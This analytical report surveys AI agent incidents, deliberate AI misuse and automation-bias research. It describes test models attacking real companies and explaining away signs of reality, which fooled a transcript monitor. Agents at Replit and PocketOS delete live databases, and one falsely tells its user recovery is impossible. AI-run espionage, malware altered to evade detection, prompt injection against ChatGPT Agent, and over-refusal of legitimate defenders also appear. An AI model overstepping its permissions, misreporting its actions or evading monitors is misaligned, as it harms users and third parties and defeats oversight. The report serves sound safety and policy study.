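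A choice Anthropic made in training may be part of the explanation. It had prepared exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and it became the finished model. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's behaviour. In later simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly wrote that it was fake.

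Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the damage. METR has an agreement with the company to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### More than one barrier

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a program that watches for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and that the challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it.

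Testers should also now tell models "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open, the old wording is false, and a model that reaches a website has some reason to conclude that the website is fake. Under the new wording, reaching a website breaks a rule whether or not the site is real.

Monitoring can fail because of what a model writes in its reasoning. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A person reading the full transcript might have been misled too.

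### Two deleted databases

Security tests are an unusual setting, since the models had orders to break in somewhere. Agents have also destroyed data during everyday programming work.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The agent still had the ability to change the live database during the freeze.

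The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback that would also reverse changes to the database, yet Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had kept relying on the agent's advice, the loss would have been permanent.

Both the customer and the hosting company published accounts of a similar deletion in April 2026. The customer was PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job on PocketOS's test system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting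 a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The model's error was to delete something without being asked and without checking what it contained. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That is plausible, but a model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them, as Anthropic learned from its own incidents. The reply also listed the safety rules that were in the agent's instructions and that it had broken anyway.

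The error could reach the live data because the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete storage. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway disagrees, writing in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed. But he concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

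Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. This is a fair description of what happened but a weak defence, because an agent that can read the files on a computer can use any password stored in them. Its real permissions therefore include the access those passwords provide, as well as the access its owner meant to grant.

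A delay before deletion would have prevented the harm. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. That may have been reasonable when the programs were scripts that engineers had written and tested for a particular job, but an agent chooses its commands as it goes along. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

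The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume, and its next most recent copy was three months old. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere and eventually recovered the newer data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether it would succeed. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the records from payment records and emails. In both this case and Replit's, the data was recoverable all along, but the people who needed it didn't know that.

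### Faults in code that AI writes

An agent can also do harm long after it finishes its work if people run faulty code it wrote. Measuring whether AI-written code has more faults than human code is harder than it sounds.

CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). The 320 changes written with AI help had an average of 10.8 problems each, compared with 6.5 for the 150 attributed to people alone. The problems ranged from security weaknesses to untidy formatting. The changes were different pieces of work by different people, so the gap may partly reflect who uses AI and for what. The company also could not be certain that the changes attributed to people contained no AI code.

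The security firm Veracode gave more than 100 models the same 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had a secure and an insecure solution, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security weakness. Using the same tasks avoids the problem of comparing different work, but no human programmers attempted them, so the figure isn't evidence that people would have done better. Both studies tested models available in 2025, and newer ones may well write safer code.

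The amount of code matters as well as its quality. If a team makes twice as many changes with AI and each contains 1.7 times as many problems, its reviewers have 3.4 times as many problems to catch. If AI code were as good as human code, they would still have twice as many.

Amazon has responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a March 2026 column in The Straits Times. The rule makes sense if senior engineers know the surrounding systems better and can spot a change that works by itself but breaks something else. It also gives the extra work to the people with the least time to spare. Suppose eight senior engineers share 120 reviews a day, and each review takes 20 minutes. Each engineer would spend five hours a day reviewing, or ten if AI doubled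 the number of changes.

Reviewers under this sort of pressure look for shortcuts, and approvals that rely on them add little protection. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Anthropic had a similar bottleneck with its training environments, the software that sets and scores a model's training tasks. By spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Its teams had to fix those environments before using them again. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Stopping work is expensive, but a sign-off rule alone doesn't give reviewers time to catch up, and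 a pause does.

A rule about code changes would not have helped PocketOS either, because the agent there sent one command straight to the hosting company without submitting a change for approval.

| Case | Fault | Condition that let it do harm | Barrier that was missing or might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Model assumed that the company was part of the exercise | Open internet connection; fictional target with a real company's name | Instructions that ruled out other systems |
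| Mythos 5 publishes a harmful package | Model explained away signs that the internet was real | Open connection; hacking filters off for the test | A live monitor that blocks actions |
| Research model enters an unrelated system | Model kept searching after its target shut down | Open connection; a task it could no longer complete | Permission to end a broken task |
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | Model broke its own target, then attacked another machine | Open connection; stop command that didn't work | A tested stop command |
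| Replit deletes a live database | Agent changed data during a freeze | Credentials for live data; test and live systems shared a database | A separate test database |
| PocketOS loses its live database | Agent deleted a volume without checking its contents | Access token with far more power than its purpose required | A delay before deletion; backups that the customer could find |
| AI-written code | Security weaknesses and faulty logic | More changes than reviewers can read carefully | Senior sign-off, with enough time to do it |

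## Deliberate misuse: what AI adds to fraud, hacking and abuse

Unlike the loss of PocketOS's database, deliberate misuse involves someone who wants to cause harm. People committed fraud and broke into computers long before language models existed, so a crime in which someone used AI isn't necessarily one that AI made possible. To judge what AI added, we need to compare what the person did with what they could have done without it.

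### Uplift and the cost of an attempt

Uplift is an attacker's probability of success with AI minus their probability of success with only the other means available, such as a search engine or a textbook. Suppose 100 people with no training try to break into a small firm's network, and four succeed using a search engine and free tools. If 19 out of another 100 untrained people succeed when they also have an AI model, the uplift is 19% − 4%, or 15 percentage points. Professional hackers might succeed 90% of the time without AI and 95% with it, an uplift of only five points, though they are far more likely to get in. An uplift figure therefore means little without a description of the attackers and the tools they already had.

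Uplift per attempt also leaves out the price of each attempt. Suppose a swindler with €1,000 pays someone €2 to write each message. If 1% of the 500 recipients fall for them, there are five victims. If an AI model writes each message for 5 cents, the swindler can send 20,000 and, at the same success rate, find 200 victims, although the uplift per message is zero. Even if the AI's messages worked half as often, there would be 100 victims. Cheap attempts matter most for crimes that someone can repeat on thousands of strangers, and less when each failure might alert the target or the attack needs materials that are hard to get.

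Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" more broadly, to mean how much more harm an attacker does with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This includes attempts that take little effort. Nobody can watch the same attacker commit the same crime without AI, so any statement about uplift in a real incident is partly a guess.

### Fraud and impersonation

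A fraudster can use AI to imitate a particular person's voice or face, or to hold fluent conversations with thousands of people at once. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and others in which ordinary people sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative.

Tests suggest that such impersonation is now hard to detect. In one study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people who exchanged written messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook it for a human 77% of the time. A fraud also requires the victim to agree to pay, so these figures don't measure how often frauds succeed. A frightened parent might be easier to fool than a study volunteer, and a bank clerk with a checklist might be harder to fool.

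AI can carry on deceptive conversations that would otherwise require a large staff. Anthropic found that a China-based studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. If a person needs 30 seconds to write a message, that is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or two weeks' full-time work for about 245 people. Users paid for messages and matches with coins they bought in the app.

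About one profile in four still belonged to a real gig worker, whom the studio needed to appear on live video calls when users became suspicious. Claude couldn't make those calls, though the price of doing so with AI may well fall.

Official fraud statistics can't show how much AI adds overall, because some victims are too embarrassed to go to the police and those who do go may not know that the voice on the phone was synthetic. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents shows a large rise since 2021 in reports involving AI-generated content, but more press attention could explain part of it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that individual cases of harm are well documented but the total harm is poorly measured.

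### Hacking

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude Code to carry out much of the hacking. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Some of the intrusions succeeded.

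Anthropic estimated that its model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. This figure is a share of effort, so it does not mean the attackers would have achieved only 10–20% as much without AI. They might have hired more people or attacked fewer targets.

The model also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the model overstated its findings, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results because they, like any other users, could rely on it too much.

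Less skilled criminals were already benefiting from AI by then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. A year later the company reported that lone criminals and political activists had adopted the same largely automated methods as the espionage group. In one case, criminals used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

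A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to evade a security product. When the product began to recognise the group's malicious software, the agents altered the software until it was no longer detected. Attackers used to have to spend time and money responding to each new detection, and this sort of automation shifts much of that burden back to defenders.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they aren't typical. It also examined a broader group of 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of them used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This group still includes only people caught on one company's service. The company also has reasons to present its models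 as powerful and its safeguards as effective, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check.

Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. In late November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, took several services offline after a cyberattack. Payments continued, and the department found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack appeared to be AI-enabled. But the government has not publicly identified any tool or method, so this early assessment could turn out to be wrong.

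The same article, International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, has better evidence about the general trend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which disabled services. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do, but AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, much like those of the swindler with the 5-cent messages.

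### What the hardest test network showed

Tests can show what a model can do before anyone uses it against a real victim. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional firm doing sensitive research, with separate systems for the office, management and research. The testers told the models to take control of the research systems but not how to do it. They had not planted a way in, and the models found one by doing original security research.

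Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have such a streak about 5% of the time. Still, this is a big change from the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier and weakly defended network. AISI recorded that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

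GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were cheap. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 attempts.

Several test conditions affect what the result means for a real attack:

| Test condition | What it means for a real attack |
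|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their safeguards off | An ordinary customer would face refusals and monitoring |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to intruders | A good security team might notice the attack and stop it |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login | The result shows little about breaking in from outside |
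| One Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked the newest updates | A well-maintained network could be harder to enter |
| The network was small and had no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks look quite different |
| The models worked alone | A person guiding the model, or a better harness, might do more |

Most of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but the last one made it harder. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

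Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes his point that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. This seems right, and the lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance to a firm that also has none.

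Another test used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

### Sexual imagery of real people

Some AI tools can turn ordinary photographs of a person into realistic sexual images or videos. Making a convincing fake used to take skill and time. Many of these tools are now free or cheap, and an abuser can use them anonymously.

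People already use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2%, or roughly 350, said this had happened to them. Some victims never learn that such images exist, so the true figure may be higher. In the UK, 15% of adults reported seeing pornographic deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI). One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic.

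The victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly women and girls. Most "nudify" apps explicitly target women, and abusive partners also use these deepfakes. Schools have reported pupils making and sharing such images of their classmates, but nobody has good figures on how common this is.

Labels and detection software do little for the victim of a fake sexual image. Unlike voice fraud, which fails when the victim realises that the voice is fake, the image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows that it is fake. It is more useful to stop people making the images, and one promising method is to remove sexual content from the data used to train image models. This makes the images harder to produce even if someone later removes the model's other safeguards.

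### Influence campaigns

In experiments, AI can change people's minds about as well as humans can, and sometimes better. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 8,221 people in which AI-written political propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, while real covert propaganda raised it by 23. By the strict definition, AI gave a propagandist no uplift per article. In another experiment, with 1,242 people, talking with an AI model changed participants' beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, compared with nine for talking with another person. But beliefs about trivia are easy to change, and people outside a laboratory hear competing views and can stop reading.

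AI's more obvious contribution is again to lower costs. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural voters. The company found related videos on several channels but no evidence that they reached a wider audience. A commercial operation aimed at Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its own dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic couldn't verify those numbers, and a firm that sells influence has an incentive to inflate them.

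AI has made false stories easier to write, but getting people to read them is still difficult. In most of their investigations, AI companies have found that real users shared little of this material. Only about 1% of the content that social media companies flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated, although fact-checkers may fail to recognise some AI-generated content.

The limit is weaker for a propagandist who already has an audience. Anthropic found four people using Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, and some of it aired. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude, and these outlets would have published propaganda anyway. AI probably let them produce more articles per employee, in more languages.

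### Biological and chemical weapons

The concern with biological and chemical weapons is that AI could give a novice some of the practical knowledge that scientists acquire through years of laboratory work. Models can explain published research and help work out why an experiment failed. In one test that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But to make a weapon, an attacker would also need equipment, restricted materials and the ability to carry out difficult procedures.

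Uplift studies try to measure how far AI closes that gap. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet. For legal and safety reasons, they usually set harmless tasks that need similar skills. Early studies found little or no effect. A later Anthropic study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially with planning tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. Tests by AISI also found that AI helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

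The early findings are weak evidence of safety, partly because the studies were small. Suppose three of ten people succeed with AI and one of ten succeeds without it. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. But if the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 29% of the time. A study of that size can't distinguish a large uplift from none. The models in the early studies are also out of date.

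Anthropic has described five cases of real use in which scientists, several with links to state programmes, used its models for research on dangerous viruses or toxins. It does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from the use of Claude. The cases do show that researchers will evade a company's access rules to use its models for work that could help make either a medicine or a weapon.

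### Why refusals and bans don't settle the matter

The dual-use problem is that the same help can serve a good purpose or a bad one. Someone who asks a model to find the weaknesses in a program may want to repair the program or attack it, and the two requests can be identical. If the model refuses both requests, it protects the program from one attacker but leaves the owner with an unrepaired weakness.

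Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models. In response, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Similarly, Anthropic now thinks that in advanced biology, filters alone can't separate good uses from bad ones, and that developers should offer the most capable help only to users they trust. Checking who users are seems more promising than guessing their intent from a single question, though it may shut out a small firm or a researcher without a well-known employer.

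Refusals still stop some attackers. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting an answer, would have a 59% chance of getting at least one, but real attempts are not independent, and a monitor might notice the first few and restrict the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk, and gives its monitors more context about them.

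An attacker can hide a harmful project among ordinary requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian developer of spyware, but it was less consistent when the developer asked for smaller pieces that looked like normal programming. The deception on the dating apps was harder still to recognise, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. To detect such cases, a company has to keep and compare many conversations, which reduces the privacy of its honest customers.

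Bans have limits too. After Anthropic banned one service that gave researchers covert access to its models, the operator returned within days. The service's developers also arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer biology questions that Claude would refuse. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence agency. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system ran on the agency's own computers with a different model, so the ban didn't affect it.

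### What open-weight models change

The weights of an open-weight model are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer can't see what people ask or ban those who misuse it, and users can remove its trained safeguards. Refusals and monitoring therefore mostly delay attackers rather than stop them, although the same openness lets defenders and researchers work without a company's permission.

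Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading ones, down from AISI's 2025 estimate of six to ten months. Haigh expects hacking abilities like Astra's to reach open-weight models during 2027. That date is uncertain, because AISI warned that its measurements didn't predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

Once attackers can download a model that is nearly as good as a closed one, the closed model provides little uplift over the means already available, and refusing to help prevents less harm. Refusal is mostly useful in the months before then, when defenders can repair weaknesses, take neglected systems offline and practise recovering from an attack. Haigh says none of this advice is new, only more urgent. A similar delay would be less useful for sexual imagery, since potential victims can't repair anything in advance.

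### Misuse that works through trust

Some attacks succeed because the victim relies on something normally reliable. A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was calling, and most people still treat it that way. A swindler who clones a son's voice exploits the trust his mother already has in him. She could check who is calling without relying on the voice by hanging up and calling her son on his usual number, but the swindler will usually claim an emergency to keep her from doing so.

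Learning to recognise fakes is not a reliable defence. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot than text or sound alone, which may be one reason phone calls are useful to fraudsters.

An AI agent can make a comparable mistake. It receives both its user's request and the contents of web pages or emails as text, and it can't always distinguish instructions it should follow from words it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this confusion by placing an attacker's instruction in that content, where the user may never see it.

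Government testers demonstrated the danger on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation combined this kind of attack with two ordinary software weaknesses. The full attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers were skilled and had early access to the product, so the result doesn't show how often criminals succeed.

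At the benefits office, a clerk who saw only the model's summary would have no way to tell that a sentence hidden in a payslip had produced the recommendation.

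## Automation bias: how people come to follow wrong machine advice

A clerk at the benefits office may approve a machine's wrong refusal without opening the family's payslips, even when they are within reach. This is one form of automation bias, which includes both failing to look for other evidence and giving it too little weight. It can affect competent, well-meaning people, and it doesn't require an attacker.

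### From advice to action

Four steps lead from a machine's advice to a person's action:

1. The machine gives advice or stays silent. The clerk's screen might recommend refusal, or it might show a claim with no warning attached.
2. The clerk decides whether to look for other evidence, such as the payslips or the printed income limit.
3. If that evidence contradicts the machine, the clerk decides which to believe.
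4. The clerk refuses the claim or pays it.

A clerk makes an error of commission by refusing an eligible family on the machine's advice, and an error of omission by paying a forged claim because no warning appeared. Either error can arise at step 2, because the clerk doesn't look, or at step 3, because the clerk looks but defers to the machine. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, since nothing on the screen gives the clerk a reason to stop.

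*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

### The 1999 flight simulation

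Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none, to test whether inattentive people would miss just as much without a machine. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers programmed the aid to miss six events and give six wrong instructions. They warned the students that the aid could make mistakes but said the map and gauges were always right.

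| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 wrong directives from the aid | 3.92 followed (65%) | No directives to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Both groups had the same map and gauges, so the aid must have caused most of the extra missed events.

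The aid still helped overall, as its users handled about 11 more events correctly when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. Students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed, although the paper's abstract reports that they outperformed its users. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the gap as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. That goes too far for an experiment on students with a few minutes' practice, although the engine-fire result suggests that trained pilots aren't immune.

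### Failing to look, or failing to believe

Skitka and her colleagues think automation bias is mainly a way to save effort. Searching for evidence is tiring, so people use the machine's output instead. Other researchers blame excessive trust, which could lead people to follow a machine even after seeing evidence against its advice.

The 1999 students don't seem to have thought too highly of their aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. Skitka later gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how often each source was right. Most chose the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car gave the same average result.

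Skitka concluded that people make errors of commission because they fail to check the other evidence, not because they see it and discount it. This is plausible, but participants in a written scenario are given that evidence without having to look for it, along with exact reliability figures that a clerk would rarely have. The average also doesn't show that some students in the aircraft scenario consistently leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

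Both explanations may be right in different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience to wrong advice when the contrary evidence was easy to see, but much less so when the evidence took more effort to find. People's effort seems to determine whether they find the evidence, and their trust in computers then affects whether they act on it.

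In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and automation complacency (reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well) share a cause in how people allocate attention. A busy person shifts attention from whatever the machine seems to handle well to other work. The person then misses problems that the machine misses and, when it gives wrong advice, pays too little attention to the evidence against it. Most of the time nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit.

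This account also allows for a person who looks straight at a gauge without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether people who make errors of commission give contradictory information too little weight or barely process it.

Some findings fit the account less well. The students in the 1999 study didn't follow the moving target more accurately when they had the aid, as they might have if it had freed their attention. People also show automation bias when they have only one task, such as reading a heart trace. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review that linked the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. Bias during a single task doesn't refute Parasuraman and Manzey, because attention can still wander, but it means that giving a clerk nothing else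 to do won't necessarily prevent the bias.

### Weak and strong bias, and who is to blame

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking readily accessible contrary evidence, as when a clerk at the benefits office never looks up the legal income limit. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when the clerk knows the limit, reads the payslip and still approves the wrong refusal.

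Weak bias suggests negligence, because the clerk should have looked at the evidence, but that charge is fair only if the clerk could have used it. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether somebody with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the contradiction with proper effort. If the payslip was in an archive two days away, or the clerk had an unreasonable number of files, they would not call the error automation bias.

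Jovchevski and colleagues call the fault of a clerk with strong bias "epistemic deference", which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. The clerk did look, so the fault is not carelessness. The office employs the clerk to exercise judgement, and the clerk has handed that duty to the machine. They also argue that this weakens the clerk's autonomy, because people who habitually defer may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

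It can be rational for an unsure person to follow a system with a good record, so a sceptic could reply that such people are merely unsure of themselves, not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data included too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. This looks like bias, since the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

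They are less convincing when they argue that a person's confidence is irrelevant and that results show whether trust was excessive. They cite a trial in which pathologists gave up correct estimates for wrong ones from an AI system. In other cases, the pathologists improved their estimates by following the system, and they couldn't know at the time when it was wrong. A better example is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner. Among players who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

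The distinction would be hard to apply in an investigation. A computer log can show that a clerk opened the payslip but not whether the clerk took in the number, and the clerk may not remember.

People also defer for reasons other than bias. Doctors who want to prescribe more than NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, recommends can be flagged as "overprescribers", which may damage their reputation or even cause them to lose their licence. A doctor who follows the system to avoid this may have an accurate view of its reliability.

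### When it makes sense to skip the check

Nobody can check everything. Checking pays when:

probability of error × catch rate × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a check catches 70% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs the user €500. Checking a recommendation then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × €500 = €7. If the check takes €10 worth of the user's time, the user loses €3 on average by checking, so skipping the check is rational.

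The answer changes when somebody else bears a larger loss. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs the clerk €500 in extra work and trouble, but also costs the family €5,000 in missed payments and debt:

| Losses counted | Catch rate | Total loss | Expected gain from a check | Worth €10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's only | 70% | €500 | €7.00 | No |
| Clerk's and family's | 70% | €5,500 | €77.00 | Yes |
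| Clerk's and family's, but the clerk sees only the model's summary | 5% | €5,500 | €5.50 | No |

If only the clerk's loss counts, a check is worthwhile once more than about 2.9% of recommendations are wrong. If the family's loss counts too, the threshold falls to about 0.26%. Skipping the check may therefore make sense for the clerk but be terrible for the family. In the last row, a check isn't worthwhile even when the family's loss counts, because the clerk has almost nothing to check against. Putting the payslip on the screen would help more than telling the clerk to be careful.

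The formula leaves out the harm a checker can do by overturning good advice. If the clerk in the first row wrongly rejects 1% of correct recommendations, and each mistake costs €500, the average gain falls by €4.90 to only €2.10, to set against the €10.

Users also need to know how often the system is wrong, but experience can mislead them. With an error rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that a clerk's first 50 files contain no wrong recommendation. Even if they do contain one, a clerk who doesn't check may never find out. The clerk will then underestimate the error rate, and skipping the check will seem more sensible than it is.

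In an experiment on choosing job candidates, included in Romeo and Conti's review, participants checked more thoroughly when the researchers told them that the system could make errors, but not when the researchers stressed to them that they were responsible for the decision. A reminder of responsibility may do little because it doesn't change how an error affects the user.

### What makes people rely on advice more or less

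Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on over-reliance published between January 2015 and April 2025. The experiments had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them in a single study. Healthcare was the most common subject, with 11 studies. Some experiments counted how often people agreed with wrong advice, while others measured how far people moved towards the advice or how often they switched their answer to match it. Because these measures differ, the review is a better guide to which conditions affect over-reliance than to the size of their effects.

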